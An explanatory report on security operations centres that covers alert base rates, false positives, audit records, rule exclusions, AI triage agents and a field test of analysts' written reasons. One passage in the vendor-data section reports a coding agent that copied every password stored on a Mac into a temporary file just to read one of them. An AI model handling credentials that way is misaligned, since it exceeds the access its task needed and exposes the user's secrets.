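# Reviewing AI security monitoring tools: when analysts can verify alerts and auditors can check decisions

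## How a security alert reaches an analyst and what it takes to check it

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and email for attacks and responds to them. No team can read everything these systems record, so software scans the records first. When it finds activity that may be an attack, it raises an alert, and an analyst decides whether to investigate the alert or close it as harmless.

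Security monitoring has used machine learning since the 1980s, mostly in the software that raises alerts. Language models now do some of the analyst's work as well. An AI triage agent is a system built on a language model that gathers evidence on an alert and gives a verdict on whether it is malicious or harmless. Some systems also close alerts without waiting for a person. The organisation still bears the damage if a verdict is wrong, so it needs a way to check the tools, the alerts and the decisions.

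### From log line to closed ticket

Suppose a file server in a company's finance department opens connections to forty other machines within a minute at 02:14 one night. This could be an intruder who has taken over the server and is looking for other machines to reach, or it could be the company's own vulnerability scanner, installed on that server and scheduled to run at night.

A security program on the server records which process opened the connections and which account it ran under, while an intrusion detection system on the network monitors the traffic itself. Both sensors write log entries with a time, a source and a destination.

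Something then has to flag these entries as suspicious. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) distinguishes two strategies. In signature detection, somebody writes rules in advance that describe bad behaviour, such as "more than thirty destinations from one machine in sixty seconds". Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for the machine or the user, typically with a model that has learned ordinary behaviour from past logs. Rules have difficulty catching attacks that nobody has described yet. Learned models can catch some of those, but a patient attacker may train the model to classify the intrusion as normal. AI has been used in detection for longer than in any other step of the process.

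Logs and alerts from all the sensors flow into a central store, the security information and event management system (SIEM), which also runs its own rules on the combined data. The Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, in *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), describe how much preparation this takes. One product labels a source address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", clocks run in different time zones, and the SIEM cannot match the entries until someone reconciles the labels and times. If only 10 of an organisation's 12 directory servers (the machines that manage accounts and logins) forward their logs, an attack on the other two may raise no alert.

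The alert about the file server now waits in a queue, and its position determines when someone sees it. The simplest ranking uses the severity level that the rule's author assigned. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a scheme that also uses the surrounding alerts, such as how many different rules have fired on the same machine within a short time. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic may each mean little, but on one machine within one day they might indicate malware and stolen data. The researchers measured the rankings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack alert ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight datasets, a weighted combination of five such signals averaged 0.92, against 0.72 for severity alone. Most of the data came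 from test environments and only one real company network was included, so the size of the gain elsewhere is uncertain. The scheme uses no machine learning, so it is a useful baseline for AI products that rank alerts.

Triage is the first decision on an alert, whether to dismiss it or escalate it. Tier-1 analysts, the most junior, usually make this decision and pass whatever looks serious to tier 2 for a fuller investigation. An AI triage agent queries the SIEM for activity around the alert, reads the results, perhaps queries again, and gives a verdict with a written rationale. If the investigation confirms an attack, the team responds by isolating the server, blocking traffic or revoking credentials. The team may do this by hand or through a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform, which carries out predefined steps automatically.

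Finally, somebody closes the ticket. In Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM product, that person must choose one of five classifications: true positive, benign positive ("suspicious but expected"), false positive because of incorrect alert logic, false positive because of incorrect data, or undetermined. If the scanner caused the alert, the analyst picks "benign positive". Software can also do this step. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on language-model agents for triage, describes an earlier system, AACT, that imitates analysts' actions to close benign alerts automatically and escalate critical ones. Closing alerts is probably the riskiest step to give a model, because usually nobody looks again at an alert it has closed, whereas analysts may still check one it ranked too low when they have time.

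### Counting errors when attacks are rare

A false positive is an alert on activity that is not an attack. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which draws on interviews with 21 practitioners at seven SOCs, describes two kinds. Sometimes the rule fires with no real security event behind it. More often, in the practitioners' experience, the alert is a benign trigger, meaning that the rule matched correctly but the cause was legitimate. Examples are the scanner on the file server and a warning about a vulnerable version of Java that the organisation knowingly keeps because an old system depends on it. Rewriting a rule may fix a false match, but it does little for a benign trigger, because the rule already works as intended.

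A missed attack, or false negative, can also happen in two ways. Either the attack raised no alert, or it raised one that a person or agent dismissed. Better sensors help only in the first case.

Counting any of these errors requires ground truth, meaning the best available knowledge of whether an alert was an attack. That knowledge must be independent of the verdict being tested. An analyst's earlier verdict is not enough by itself, because a tool that copied every verdict the analyst gave, including the mistakes, would score perfectly.

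Suppose that 20 of the one million events in a day are malicious, and that a detector flags 99% of the malicious events and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 1,000 false alerts and 20 true ones (19.8 on average). The usual measures are as follows.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall (detection rate) | Share of attacks that the detector flags | 99% |
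| False-negative rate | Share of attacks that it does not flag | 1% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless events that it flags | 0.1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged events that are attacks | about 2% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged events that are harmless | 99.99998% |
| Accuracy | Share of all events that it sorts correctly | 99.9% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.04 |

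These figures all describe one detector on one day. A vendor could truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy while the customer's analysts find that 49 out of 50 alerts are false alarms.

The cause is the base rate, here the share of all events that are attacks. Harmless events outnumber malicious ones by about 50,000 to one, so a one-in-a-thousand error on the harmless majority produces some fifty times as many alerts as near-perfect success on the malicious minority. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, Bayes' theorem gives

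precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

When *b* is tiny, the term with *f* dominates. Axelsson first made this argument in 1999, using a deliberately modest setting with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users, one million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is the same as in the example above. He grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each and found that a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so precision would again be about 2%.

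At ten minutes per alert, 1,020 alerts take about 170 analyst hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts who do nothing else. Raising recall from 99% to 100% would hardly change this workload. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce it to 20 hours a day and raise precision to about 17%. At a rate of 0.001%, the work would fall to five hours and precision would rise to 66%. An operator can lower the false-alarm rate by raising the alert threshold, but this usually loses some true detections as well.

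Axelsson acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, and his model covers only one kind of intrusion. It also treats each event separately, although a real attack often leaves several traces, so an analyst who misses one alert may catch the next. Later research still supports his general point. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, treats the base rate as a primary cause of overload. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured one real centre and found that attacks made up far less than 2% of alerts.

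Because attacks are rare, a detector can also score well on some measures without detecting anything. A detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.998% of the day's events correctly, compared with 99.9% for the working detector. Its negative predictive value would also be 99.998%. Axelsson called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse.

The same problem arises at triage, where the measures apply to alerts instead of events and "positive" means "escalated". The base rate here is the share of alerts that are attacks, 2% in the example. An agent that dismissed all 1,020 alerts unread would be right in 98% of its dismissals and would miss every attack. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) therefore insist on reading an agent's investigation load (the share of alerts it sends to people) together with its false-negative rate.

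*SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate incidents, uses a score that weights recall nine times as heavily as precision, because a missed attack leaves the intruder inside while a false alarm only wastes time. An organisation with a different tolerance for risk could defend a different weight. Analysts who review the detector's alerts also make mistakes. According to the same paper, tier-2 analysts recognise roughly 85–90% of true attacks and reject 70–80% of false positives. If those rates carried over to the example, which they may not, analysts would wrongly dismiss two or three of the 20 true alerts and escalate 200 to 300 harmless ones.

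### Verifying an alert while it is open

People who ask whether an organisation can trust its monitoring tend to treat three questions as one: whether the tool is accurate on average, whether an analyst can verify a particular alert now, and whether another person can check the decision later.

Validation shows how a tool performs on average. Testers run it on many cases with known ground truth and compute the measures above. These averages do not settle whether a particular alert is real. The detector has 99% recall, but 49 out of 50 of its alerts are harmless. To verify an alert, an analyst has to find out what actually happened on the file server. An auditor later checks whether the analyst's decision was justified by the evidence available at the time, which does not depend on whether the decision turned out to be right. If the analyst wrote nothing down, the auditor has nothing to examine,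 however thorough the verification was.

An analyst needs access to the evidence to verify an alert. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (2025), sort this evidence into four kinds and recommend an order for checking them. The analyst first checks whether the alert is relevant to the organisation, then looks at related alerts, then at the behaviour of the internal machine involved, and finally at evidence of the attack itself, including any sign that it succeeded. For the file server, this means checking that the rule applies to such a machine, looking for other alerts on it that night, identifying the process that opened the connections, and finding out whether any of the forty machines accepted a login.

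In an earlier evaluation by the same group, following this order raised the odds of a correct classification by 167%, so an analyst who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right about 80%. The researchers also watched five junior analysts at a commercial SOC carry out 400 investigations in their own way, and found that they often relied on assumptions without considering all the relevant evidence. The sample is narrow, since all five were interns with about three months' experience, but people like them often do tier-1 work.

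A search that returns no records may mean that nothing happened, that the analyst searched the wrong hour, or that the server never forwarded its logs. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* warns that staff can mistake a failed query for there being nothing to report. Alerts can also be hard to check because of how they are generated. An alert from a rule shows which condition matched, but an alert from a learned model may give only a score. The practitioners whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed counted such "black-box" alarms among the main faults of their tools.

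The logs alone may not be enough, because traffic from the company's scanner can look the same as traffic from an intruder's. The analyst needs local context from a scan schedule, a machine inventory, or a colleague who remembers installing the scanner. In a survey of 20 practitioners by Alahmadi and colleagues, 15 agreed that keeping up with changing network configurations is difficult but necessary for diagnosing an alert. Outsourcing makes this harder because an outside analyst is less likely to know the customer's habits. Five of the seven SOCs in the interviews were outside providers.

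Analysts also have little time to check each alert. A team of five has 40 working hours a day between them, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each of 1,020 alerts. Some SOCs also judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, which rewards them for dismissing alerts quickly. A long run of alerts that reveal no real threat leads to alert fatigue, a decline in attention and care. In 2000, Axelsson expected this based on research in power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had yet run the experiments in computer security. Practitioners disagree about whether false positives are a serious problem. Those in a study by Kokulu and colleagues did not think so, but 14 of the 20 in the later Alahmadi survey said that their tools frequently produced them. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, if some analysts do not count benign triggers as false positives.

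An AI agent can ease the shortage of time, but it brings a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A fluent rationale can make a tired analyst even less likely to open the logs.

The analyst also needs authority to act, starting with asking the account's owner what they were doing at 02:14. If the answer is alarming, somebody must be able to disconnect the server, even if the finance department loses a morning's work. An alert can fail at this point, as one did in the 2013 attack on the American retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a newly installed tool detected the malware and the company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alert to the SOC in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Most SOCs also avoid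 automatic action because a false positive could interrupt the business.

### Auditing a decision after the ticket is closed

An auditor who arrives months later depends on the audit record, which needs to hold at least:

- the alert as it first appeared, with the version of the rule or model that raised it;
- the evidence that the analyst or agent examined, including searches that failed or returned nothing;
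- the verdict and the time of the decision;
- the reasons that connect the evidence to the verdict;
- who or what decided, which for an AI agent means the model version and its instructions, and whether a person approved the result.

Ordinary practice can fall well short of this. Microsoft requires a classification in Sentinel but only advises the analyst to add a descriptive comment. A ticket marked "benign positive" with the comment "scanner" gives the verdict and part of the reason, but it doesn't show whether anyone checked the scan schedule or just assumed there was one.

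Tsegai and colleagues built a more complete record into their own triage agent. Its ledger lists the alert, the evidence retrieved, each proposed verdict, the objections to it and the final decision, in the order they occurred. The system can add entries but cannot overwrite them, so an auditor can see when the agent changed its verdict and what it had found by then. The auditor still needs to check any written rationale against that evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for a verdict that the evidence does not support.

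The raw logs must also be kept. The SIEM and SOAR guidance suggests that organisations new to detection start by keeping administrative and security logs for at least a year, and the informational logs that give context for 90 days. It also advises sending original logs to a separate repository before the SIEM processes them, since processing can damage their integrity. Ninety days is much shorter than the 241 days that *CORTEX*, citing an IBM figure for 2025, gives for identifying and containing a breach. By then an auditor could still find the login events from the night of the alert, but might not find the entries that would have shown the scanner running.

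Dismissed alerts are harder to audit than escalated ones, partly because nobody checks the decision. If a tier-1 analyst escalates a harmless alert, a tier-2 analyst finds the mistake within hours or days, but if the tier-1 analyst dismisses a real attack, the mistake may stay hidden until the attacker does visible damage. Dismissals can also require less paperwork. At the SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied, analysts had to hand over the information they had collected when they escalated an alert, but not when they dismissed one.

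The number of alerts makes the problem worse. Suppose that 1,000 dismissed alerts include two missed attacks. A supervisor who re-examines 50 of them at random has about a 10% chance of drawing at least one missed attack, and would need to re-examine nearly 780 for a 95% chance. The supervisor can also target the sample, for instance at dismissals on important servers or those where every search came back empty, but a targeted sample will miss whatever its designer did not think of.

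Analysts commonly reduce noisy alerts by writing exceptions into the rule, which leaves auditors no decision to check when the rule would otherwise have fired. For example, an analyst tired of alerts from the nightly scanner can stop the rule from firing for that server. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how such exceptions accumulate, contrasts this with triage, which deals with the alerts a rule produces without changing the rule. The exception is permanent, so if an intruder later takes over the file server and scans the network from it, the rule will raise no alert and an auditor will have no ticket to reopen.

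## Years of alerts at one operations centre: how few were attacks

An analyst who adds an exception for the nightly scanner assumes that the alerts it removes are harmless. Checking that assumption requires knowing what a SOC's alerts consist of, and few SOCs let outsiders examine them. Yang and colleagues gained access to the nine-person SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research centre at the University of Illinois with more than 17,000 users. Parts of NCSA's network are open to outside researchers by design, so both legitimate and hostile connections can come from anywhere in the world.

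### Sorting 14.4 million alerts

The researchers collected 115.6 million alerts that Zeek, an open-source network monitor, raised between April 2018 and July 2022, with a gap of about four months in late 2020. They had no access to alerts from security programs on individual machines, so the SOC's total number of alerts was higher. The daily average fell from about 135,000 alerts before the gap to 25,000 after it. Heavy scanning by a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) had inflated the earlier figure, and the SOC had also improved its rules by the later period.

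Yang and colleagues sorted alerts by cause only for the later period, partly because the labelling relied on a system the SOC had by then that automatically blocked some attackers. The shares below therefore cover 578 days and 14.4 million alerts.

| Cause | How the researchers labelled it | Alerts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attack | Matched the alert to a forensic incident report by network address and date | 1,114 | 0.01% |
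| Failed attempt | The automatic system blocked the source, and no benign trigger explained the alert | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | Went through each type of alert with two SOC analysts and wrote rules to pick out legitimate causes | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | Everything else | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

Some of these labels are more reliable than others. The incident reports come closest to ground truth because they rest on forensic investigations, which took 53 days on average where the dates are known. The label for failed attempts depends largely on the verdict of one of the SOC's own tools. The address that looked like the most persistent attacker, active on 573 days, belonged to an undocumented scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the blocking system. The researchers labelled alerts as benign triggers only when they had clear evidence, so 48.91% is a minimum. The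 unknown alerts could include attacks that nobody noticed.

The 0.01% figure is a share of alerts and is a poor guide to the number of attacks. All 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, and one of those produced 1,101 of them. In that attack, in November 2021, an intruder entered a database server through an account that had no password, then used the server to scan other networks and guess passwords. If the intruder had not set off those alerts, successful attacks would have accounted for 13 of the 14.4 million alerts, or about one in a million.

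### What a filter could remove

A few causes accounted for most of the benign triggers. Outside security firms testing NCSA's defences set off 2.7 million alerts, nearly all in early 2022 while checking for Log4j, a serious software vulnerability. Another 2.6 million alerts mostly reported failures in Zeek's own logging. About 1.4 million came from a rule meant to catch hijacked machines. It fired when an outside domain name pointed to an address inside NCSA, but partner projects legitimately hosted websites this way. Scans made up about 97% of the failed attempts.

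A SOC could take much of this out of the analysts' queue at little risk. The blocking system already handled 44.9% of alerts without an analyst, which left about 13,800 a day. A SOC can filter out alerts caused by hired testers, using the testers' addresses and the dates of the test, so that the exception expires when the test ends. It can send logging failures to whoever maintains the sensors. Someone does need to read those, because gaps in the logs matter later. For two successful attacks in the earlier period, the researchers could not find alerts mentioned in the incident reports because log entries were missing.

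Other benign triggers take more work to identify. Somebody had to list the projects by hand to recognise the partner websites. The researchers also found 384 internal machines that had set off scanning alerts for no recorded reason. Some were running web crawlers, or scanners that other departments had installed without properly informing the SOC. A filter cannot safely exclude such a machine until someone finds out what it is doing.

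Removing every identified benign trigger and failed attempt would still leave about 5,900 unknown alerts a day. If all nine team members spent eight hours a day only on these, each alert would get 44 seconds of one person's time. A SOC like this one therefore has to group or rank the remaining alerts, even after aggressive filtering.

Filtering out failed attempts can also discard useful evidence. About a month before the database intrusion, the same attacker had scanned NCSA on five days, raising five alerts. Nobody could reasonably have picked out those alerts at the time, but they help an investigator reconstruct the attack. It therefore makes sense to block the source and close the alert but keep the record.

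Zeek itself discards some of this evidence. When one address scans 200 machines, Zeek writes a single summary alert that doesn't list the targets. Yang and colleagues recovered many of the missing targets from separate connection logs, which raised the number of identified target addresses from about 18,000 to 69,000. NCSA keeps those logs for only two years, so an auditor could not repeat the recovery after that.

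Four of the 11 successful attacks in the two periods raised no relevant alert, so filtering alerts could not have helped to find them. Account owners noticed two of these attacks, and other people or tools found the other two. Some of the intruders had used stolen accounts and done little that was visible on the network, such as copying a few credentials or sending a small number of phishing emails. In one of the four attacks, the intruder had installed software to mine cryptocurrency. The SOC responded by writing a new rule, which added to the alert load but improved detection: it later caught another case of mining with a single alert, on a day with 24,921 alerts in total.

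### From repeated alerts to blind spots

At NCSA, logging failures alone produced about 4,400 alerts a day on average. An analyst who opens a few hundred of these has good reason to expect that the next one won't be an attack. There were only three known successful attacks in 19 months, so an analyst could also go months without seeing an alert that mattered.

Ndichu and colleagues write that analysts facing such a stream of alerts skim by severity, rely too heavily on the scores their tools assign, and write rules that suppress whole classes of alerts. Each of these shortcuts saves time but can cause analysts to miss an attack.

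An analyst who skims by severity reads the alerts marked "critical" and leaves the rest. But the person who wrote the rule usually chose that label without knowing the network where the rule would run. In the tests by Uetz and colleagues, ranking by severity alone performed very unevenly across the datasets, and an AUROC one standard deviation below the average would be 0.51, barely better than chance. If an intruder sets off only medium-severity rules, the analyst may never read those alerts.

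Suppression goes further because it removes the alert altogether. A narrow exclusion for one program loses less than silencing the whole rule, but narrow exclusions accumulate. *The Exclusion Ratchet* traced them through nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. According to the paper, noise gives people an immediate reason to add an exclusion, but removing one requires finding out why it exists, and nobody is responsible for doing that. Exclusions lasted about as long even when they applied to the collection's only rule for a particular attack technique.

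The risk from an exclusion depends on whether an attacker can meet its conditions. If a rule ignores any program called "backup.exe", an intruder can give the malware that name. A program with no special privileges could use this kind of trick on 64.1% of the exclusions that specified a file path. Another 33.0% named a protected location, where the attacker would first need permission to write files. A team with little time could start by reviewing the first group. These figures come from published rules, and an organisation that uses those rules will have added its own exclusions and may review them more or less often.

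The evidence that analysts themselves become less careful is thinner. Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue through three quantities: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly call malicious, and the loss of accuracy over a shift,

Δ*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(0) − *Q*(*t*),

where *Q*(*t*) is the analyst's accuracy at time *t* in the shift. On their definition, fatigue emerges when at least one of these exceeds what the SOC can tolerate. However, the number of undecided alerts can grow simply because more alerts arrive, even if every analyst is as careful as before. The loss of accuracy is the most direct measure of declining care, and for that they cite interviews and practitioners' reports instead of measured values of *Q*.

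The NCSA data record alerts and incidents but not how attentively anyone read the alerts. In the database intrusion, the first alert came at 03:44 and an analyst blocked the server at 07:11. Fatigue may have contributed to the delay, but so may the early hour. NCSA's SOC has fewer people available at night, and it discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m.

### The dispute over false positives

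For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed 18 analysts and managers, 15 of whom said that false positives were not a major issue. According to the paper's introduction, nobody considered false positives a major issue, but in its results one of the eight analysts and two of the ten managers did.

All the participants corrected false positives by hand, and one manager said the team was good at it. Another said that eliminating every false positive was possible but would mean missing some real attacks. False positives may therefore have looked like a small problem partly because these teams were already tuning their rules. If so, some of the harm would be missed attacks.

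The disagreement also depends on what people count as a false positive. Kokulu and colleagues define it as legitimate activity that a system flags as malicious, which seems to include benign triggers. Their interviewees may have used the term differently, as one manager said that the false-positive rate rises when employees do something they should not. At NCSA, the researchers counted the mining case that the new rule caught, a breach of internal policy, among the 11 successful attacks. Similar behaviour might therefore count as a false positive at one SOC and an attack at another.

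The results for the NCSA alerts depend a lot on which of three possible definitions we use. The ranges are wide because the unknown alerts could belong to any category.

| What counts as a false positive | Share of NCSA's alerts |
| --- | --- |
| Only alerts whose rule matched by mistake | 0–24% |
| Mistaken matches and benign triggers | 49–73% |
| Every alert without a successful attack behind it | 76–99.99% |

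Two analysts could read the same queue and truthfully report that false positives are a minor nuisance or nearly all of the alerts, depending on how they define the term. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules at an outsourced SOC, comes close to the broadest definition of a false positive. It treats an alert as a true positive if the investigation led to an incident report for the customer. The SOC does not report most unsuccessful attacks, so alerts about those attacks count as false positives. This suits a customer who wants to hear only about problems that need action, but it works less well for an AI tool, because a model trained on those labels would learn to treat a failed attack as harmless. Yang and colleagues point out that a model that learns to flag every attempt will produce even more alerts that need no response. They recommend separate categories for failed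 attempts and benign triggers.

Kokulu's participants may also have been describing part of the same burden when they made their most common complaint, low visibility. Among the analysts, 71% said that they lacked a full picture of the devices on their network and how these were connected, as did 60% of the managers. Without a complete inventory, analysts have to ask around about many benign triggers that they could otherwise close in seconds. The interviews can't settle this question, because nobody counted alerts and managers chose some of the analysts who took part. In the NCSA study, harmless alerts vastly outnumbered those from successful attacks, but how many attacks analysts miss as a result is uncertain.

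### Vendor surveys and field data up to 2026

Security vendors publish much larger surveys, but their figures are hard to use. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports a survey by Prophet Security, which sells AI tools for SOCs, in which 250 respondents said their teams left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated. Prophet Security's own *AI SOC Statistics* gives a figure of about 40% for 2025. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports that a survey of 1,450 people by another vendor, Vectra AI, found that 63% of alerts went unaddressed.

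Part of the spread may come from what respondents count as investigating. NCSA's system blocked the sources of 44.9% of alerts with no analyst involved, and a respondent could reasonably count those as investigated or not. Alert volumes are also hard to compare, because Prophet Security reported an average of 960 alerts a day in 2025, whereas *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) gives the vendor's new median as roughly 100. A few very large organisations can pull an average far above the median, so these figures don't show that the load fell.

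Prophet Security also found that 60% of respondents knew of an uninvestigated alert that later became a material incident. This is a share of respondents, so it doesn't show what proportion of ignored alerts turned out to matter. These vendors sell products that they say will reduce the problem, which is another reason for caution.

Recent field data are scarcer. In one week, Uetz and colleagues recorded 15,060 alerts from just six rules of one tool in a company network. Some came from an attack they had simulated. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automating investigations, examined 596 randomly chosen alerts from a working SOC. More than half were of a kind new to that SOC, while others recurred for over a week. Exclusions can filter out the recurring alerts, but new ones need investigation. Analysts took 10 to 20 minutes on each high-severity alert. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core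 studies, and only a few tested a tool in production or in the field.

Employees' own AI tools have become a new source of harmless alerts. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) analyses 16.9 million alerts handled by Intezer, a vendor of automated triage. About 73,000, or 0.43%, were related to AI, but their monthly number rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Intezer classified 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as genuine security risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. The confirmed attacks were phishing emails that used the names of well-known AI companies as bait, and none came from an organisation's own AI agent.

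Coding agents set off alerts because they open command shells, read stored credentials and download software, much as an intruder would. Even the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop app triggered a rule for ransomware. Severity was also a poor guide here, since 55% of all alerts rated critical came from one rule at one customer, triggered by a coding agent setting up its working environment.

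A SOC could exclude coding agents from the noisiest rules, but a broad exclusion would also hide the 5.8% of alerts that Intezer considered risky. In one case an agent copied every password stored on a Mac into a temporary file because it needed to read one of them. There was no attacker, so the alert would count as a false positive under any definition that requires an attack, but the company would still want to know what happened. Analysts who can choose only between "malicious" and "harmless" have no good way to record such a case.

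These agents also make it harder to verify an alert by asking the account's owner. They act with the employee's credentials, often without the employee knowing what they have done. If an employee denied running a suspicious command, that used to be a strong hint that someone had taken over the machine. Now the analyst must first check whether an agent ran it. Fishbein suggests keeping agents in isolated environments, which limits what they can reach and makes their actions easier to tell apart from the user's.

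Intezer's platform automatically closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts, escalated 5.4% to a person, and flagged the rest for follow-up. It classified only 79.8% as benign, so it must have closed at least 1.9%, or roughly 1,400 alerts, without a benign verdict. Fishbein doesn't explain why. The only published check on the closures is Intezer's own classification, so outsiders can't tell how many were mistakes.

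## A field test of whether analysts can explain their decisions

An auditor can ask an analyst why they closed an alert, but the analyst may not have a good answer. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested this with 12 full-time analysts at one SOC in the region of Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

### Twelve analysts and six cases

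The researchers chose six cases from the SOC's own past alerts, recent enough that the network had not changed but old enough that the analysts would not remember them. The cases contained 24 alerts and more than 30,000 logged events. In April 2025 the analysts worked through them alone, using their everyday SIEM, ticketing platform and database of the company's machines. They had 30 minutes in total, about five per case, and could not use AI, which they did not normally use at work. They classified each case as a true or a false positive and explained why in their own words. The researchers counted benign triggers, which made up at least 49% of the alerts at NCSA, as false positives.

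Three researchers graded the explanations. They generally accepted one if it showed that the analyst understood the cause, or if it would help a colleague. They rejected explanations that said only "this is suspicious" for an attack or "everything is normal" for a false positive. An explanation automatically failed if the verdict was wrong.

The analysts gave the right verdict in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%. They wrote explanations for 57 of those verdicts, and only 22 of the explanations (39%) gave the true cause.

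| Cause of the alerts | Correct verdict | Analysts with the right verdict | Analysts with an accepted explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False positive | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that a firewall rule allowed | False positive | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked attempt to contact an attacker's server | True positive | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | False positive | 9 | 2 |
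| Repeated packets on an unstable Wi-Fi connection | False positive | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script that a security program quarantined | True positive | 10 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 23, one more than the total in the paper, but this hardly changes the result. The 83% is less impressive given that calling all six cases false positives would have scored 67%. On the two attacks, the analysts were right 19 times out of 24, called the attack a false positive four times, and gave no verdict once. Security tools had already blocked both attacks, so these mistakes would probably have done little damage.

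### An easy case and a hard one

The first case resembles the file server that connected to forty machines at night. The company's vulnerability scanner, Nessus, had probed other machines on schedule and set off 15 alerts within four hours. Analysts could look up the source address in the database of machines and find that it belonged to the scanner. All 12 gave the right verdict, and eight named the scan as the cause. The graders rejected the explanation "client access to the internet", which would fit much ordinary traffic.

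Analysts found the second case easy to classify but hard to explain. Machines in the developers' part of the network had opened outside connections, which raised four alerts over 48 hours. The firewall let the traffic through because a rule explicitly allowed certain tests by developers. Eleven of the twelve analysts correctly called this a false positive, and the other gave no answer. Some analysts confirmed that they had relied on what felt normal.

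The graders accepted only one analyst's explanation, "developer test". Another analyst wrote "download Ubuntu", referring to a version of Linux. That may have described the traffic accurately, but this SOC treats such downloads as true positives because they can hide malicious activity. The download alone would have been a reason to escalate the alert, which was harmless only because of the developer rule.

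The graders disagreed even about the accepted answer. One thought "developer test" was too vague, while the grader who knew the SOC found it clear enough in context. The analyst's colleague might need only those two words, but an outside auditor would probably want to know which firewall rule the analyst had in mind.

### Experience, confidence and missing information

Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain their verdicts well. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasons, while another who thought poorly of their own SOC skills gave several usable ones. One analyst finished in 18 minutes and expressed high confidence without having looked at the addresses and domains in the alerts.

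Moosmann and colleagues attribute the better explanations to how the analysts worked. The strongest analysts compared several log fields, checked the SIEM against the database of machines and looked for related events. This seems plausible, but it rests on comparing a few individuals. Two of the three analysts the paper names as top performers gave only two accepted explanations each, while an analyst outside that group gave three. Nobody gave more than four. None of the 12 had worked in a SOC for more than three years, so the study can't show whether longer SOC experience would help.

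In a questionnaire afterwards, participants often blamed missing information. They wanted to know what a machine was for, who owned an address or which port a connection used. Nearly all of this was in the logs or the database, but they had not found it in the time available, so collecting more logs would not have helped them much. The Windows case alone had 31,518 events. Many analysts noticed that the traffic was regular but overlooked the domain name that identified it as a connection check. Showing each machine's role and owner on the alert itself, as the researchers recommend, might have helped.

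Most participants said 30 minutes was too short. Moosmann and colleagues compare their results with a 2024 experiment in which four analysts took a median of ten minutes per alert and got 36 of 40 right, although those analysts also had to think aloud, which slows people down. Working alone was also a handicap, because 92% of participants said they normally consult colleagues when unsure. Some may have known the cause but worded it badly, perhaps because they had little practice in writing reasons.

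The researchers picked the six cases by hand and do not claim their results hold for other SOCs. The graders initially agreed on 82% of their ratings, and the correct answer in one case is uncertain. The paper lists the Windows connection checks as a false positive, but a footnote calls the alert a true alarm because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts' accuracy falls from 83% to 75%, and nine people who seemed to be right had dismissed a real problem.

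### Right verdicts that an auditor could not defend

A supervisor who checked only the verdicts would pass all 60 correct ones, although 35 came with a wrong or vague reason and three with none. The reasons matter if somebody later questions a decision. If a manager asked why the SOC dismissed the developers' traffic, the answer "Download Ubuntu" would count against the decision, because the SOC regards that as a reason to investigate.

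A wrong reason also causes trouble when other people reuse it. A colleague who finds the old ticket might dismiss a malicious download for the same reason. An engineer might write an exclusion for Ubuntu downloads across the whole network, even though the firewall rule justified one only for the developers' machines.

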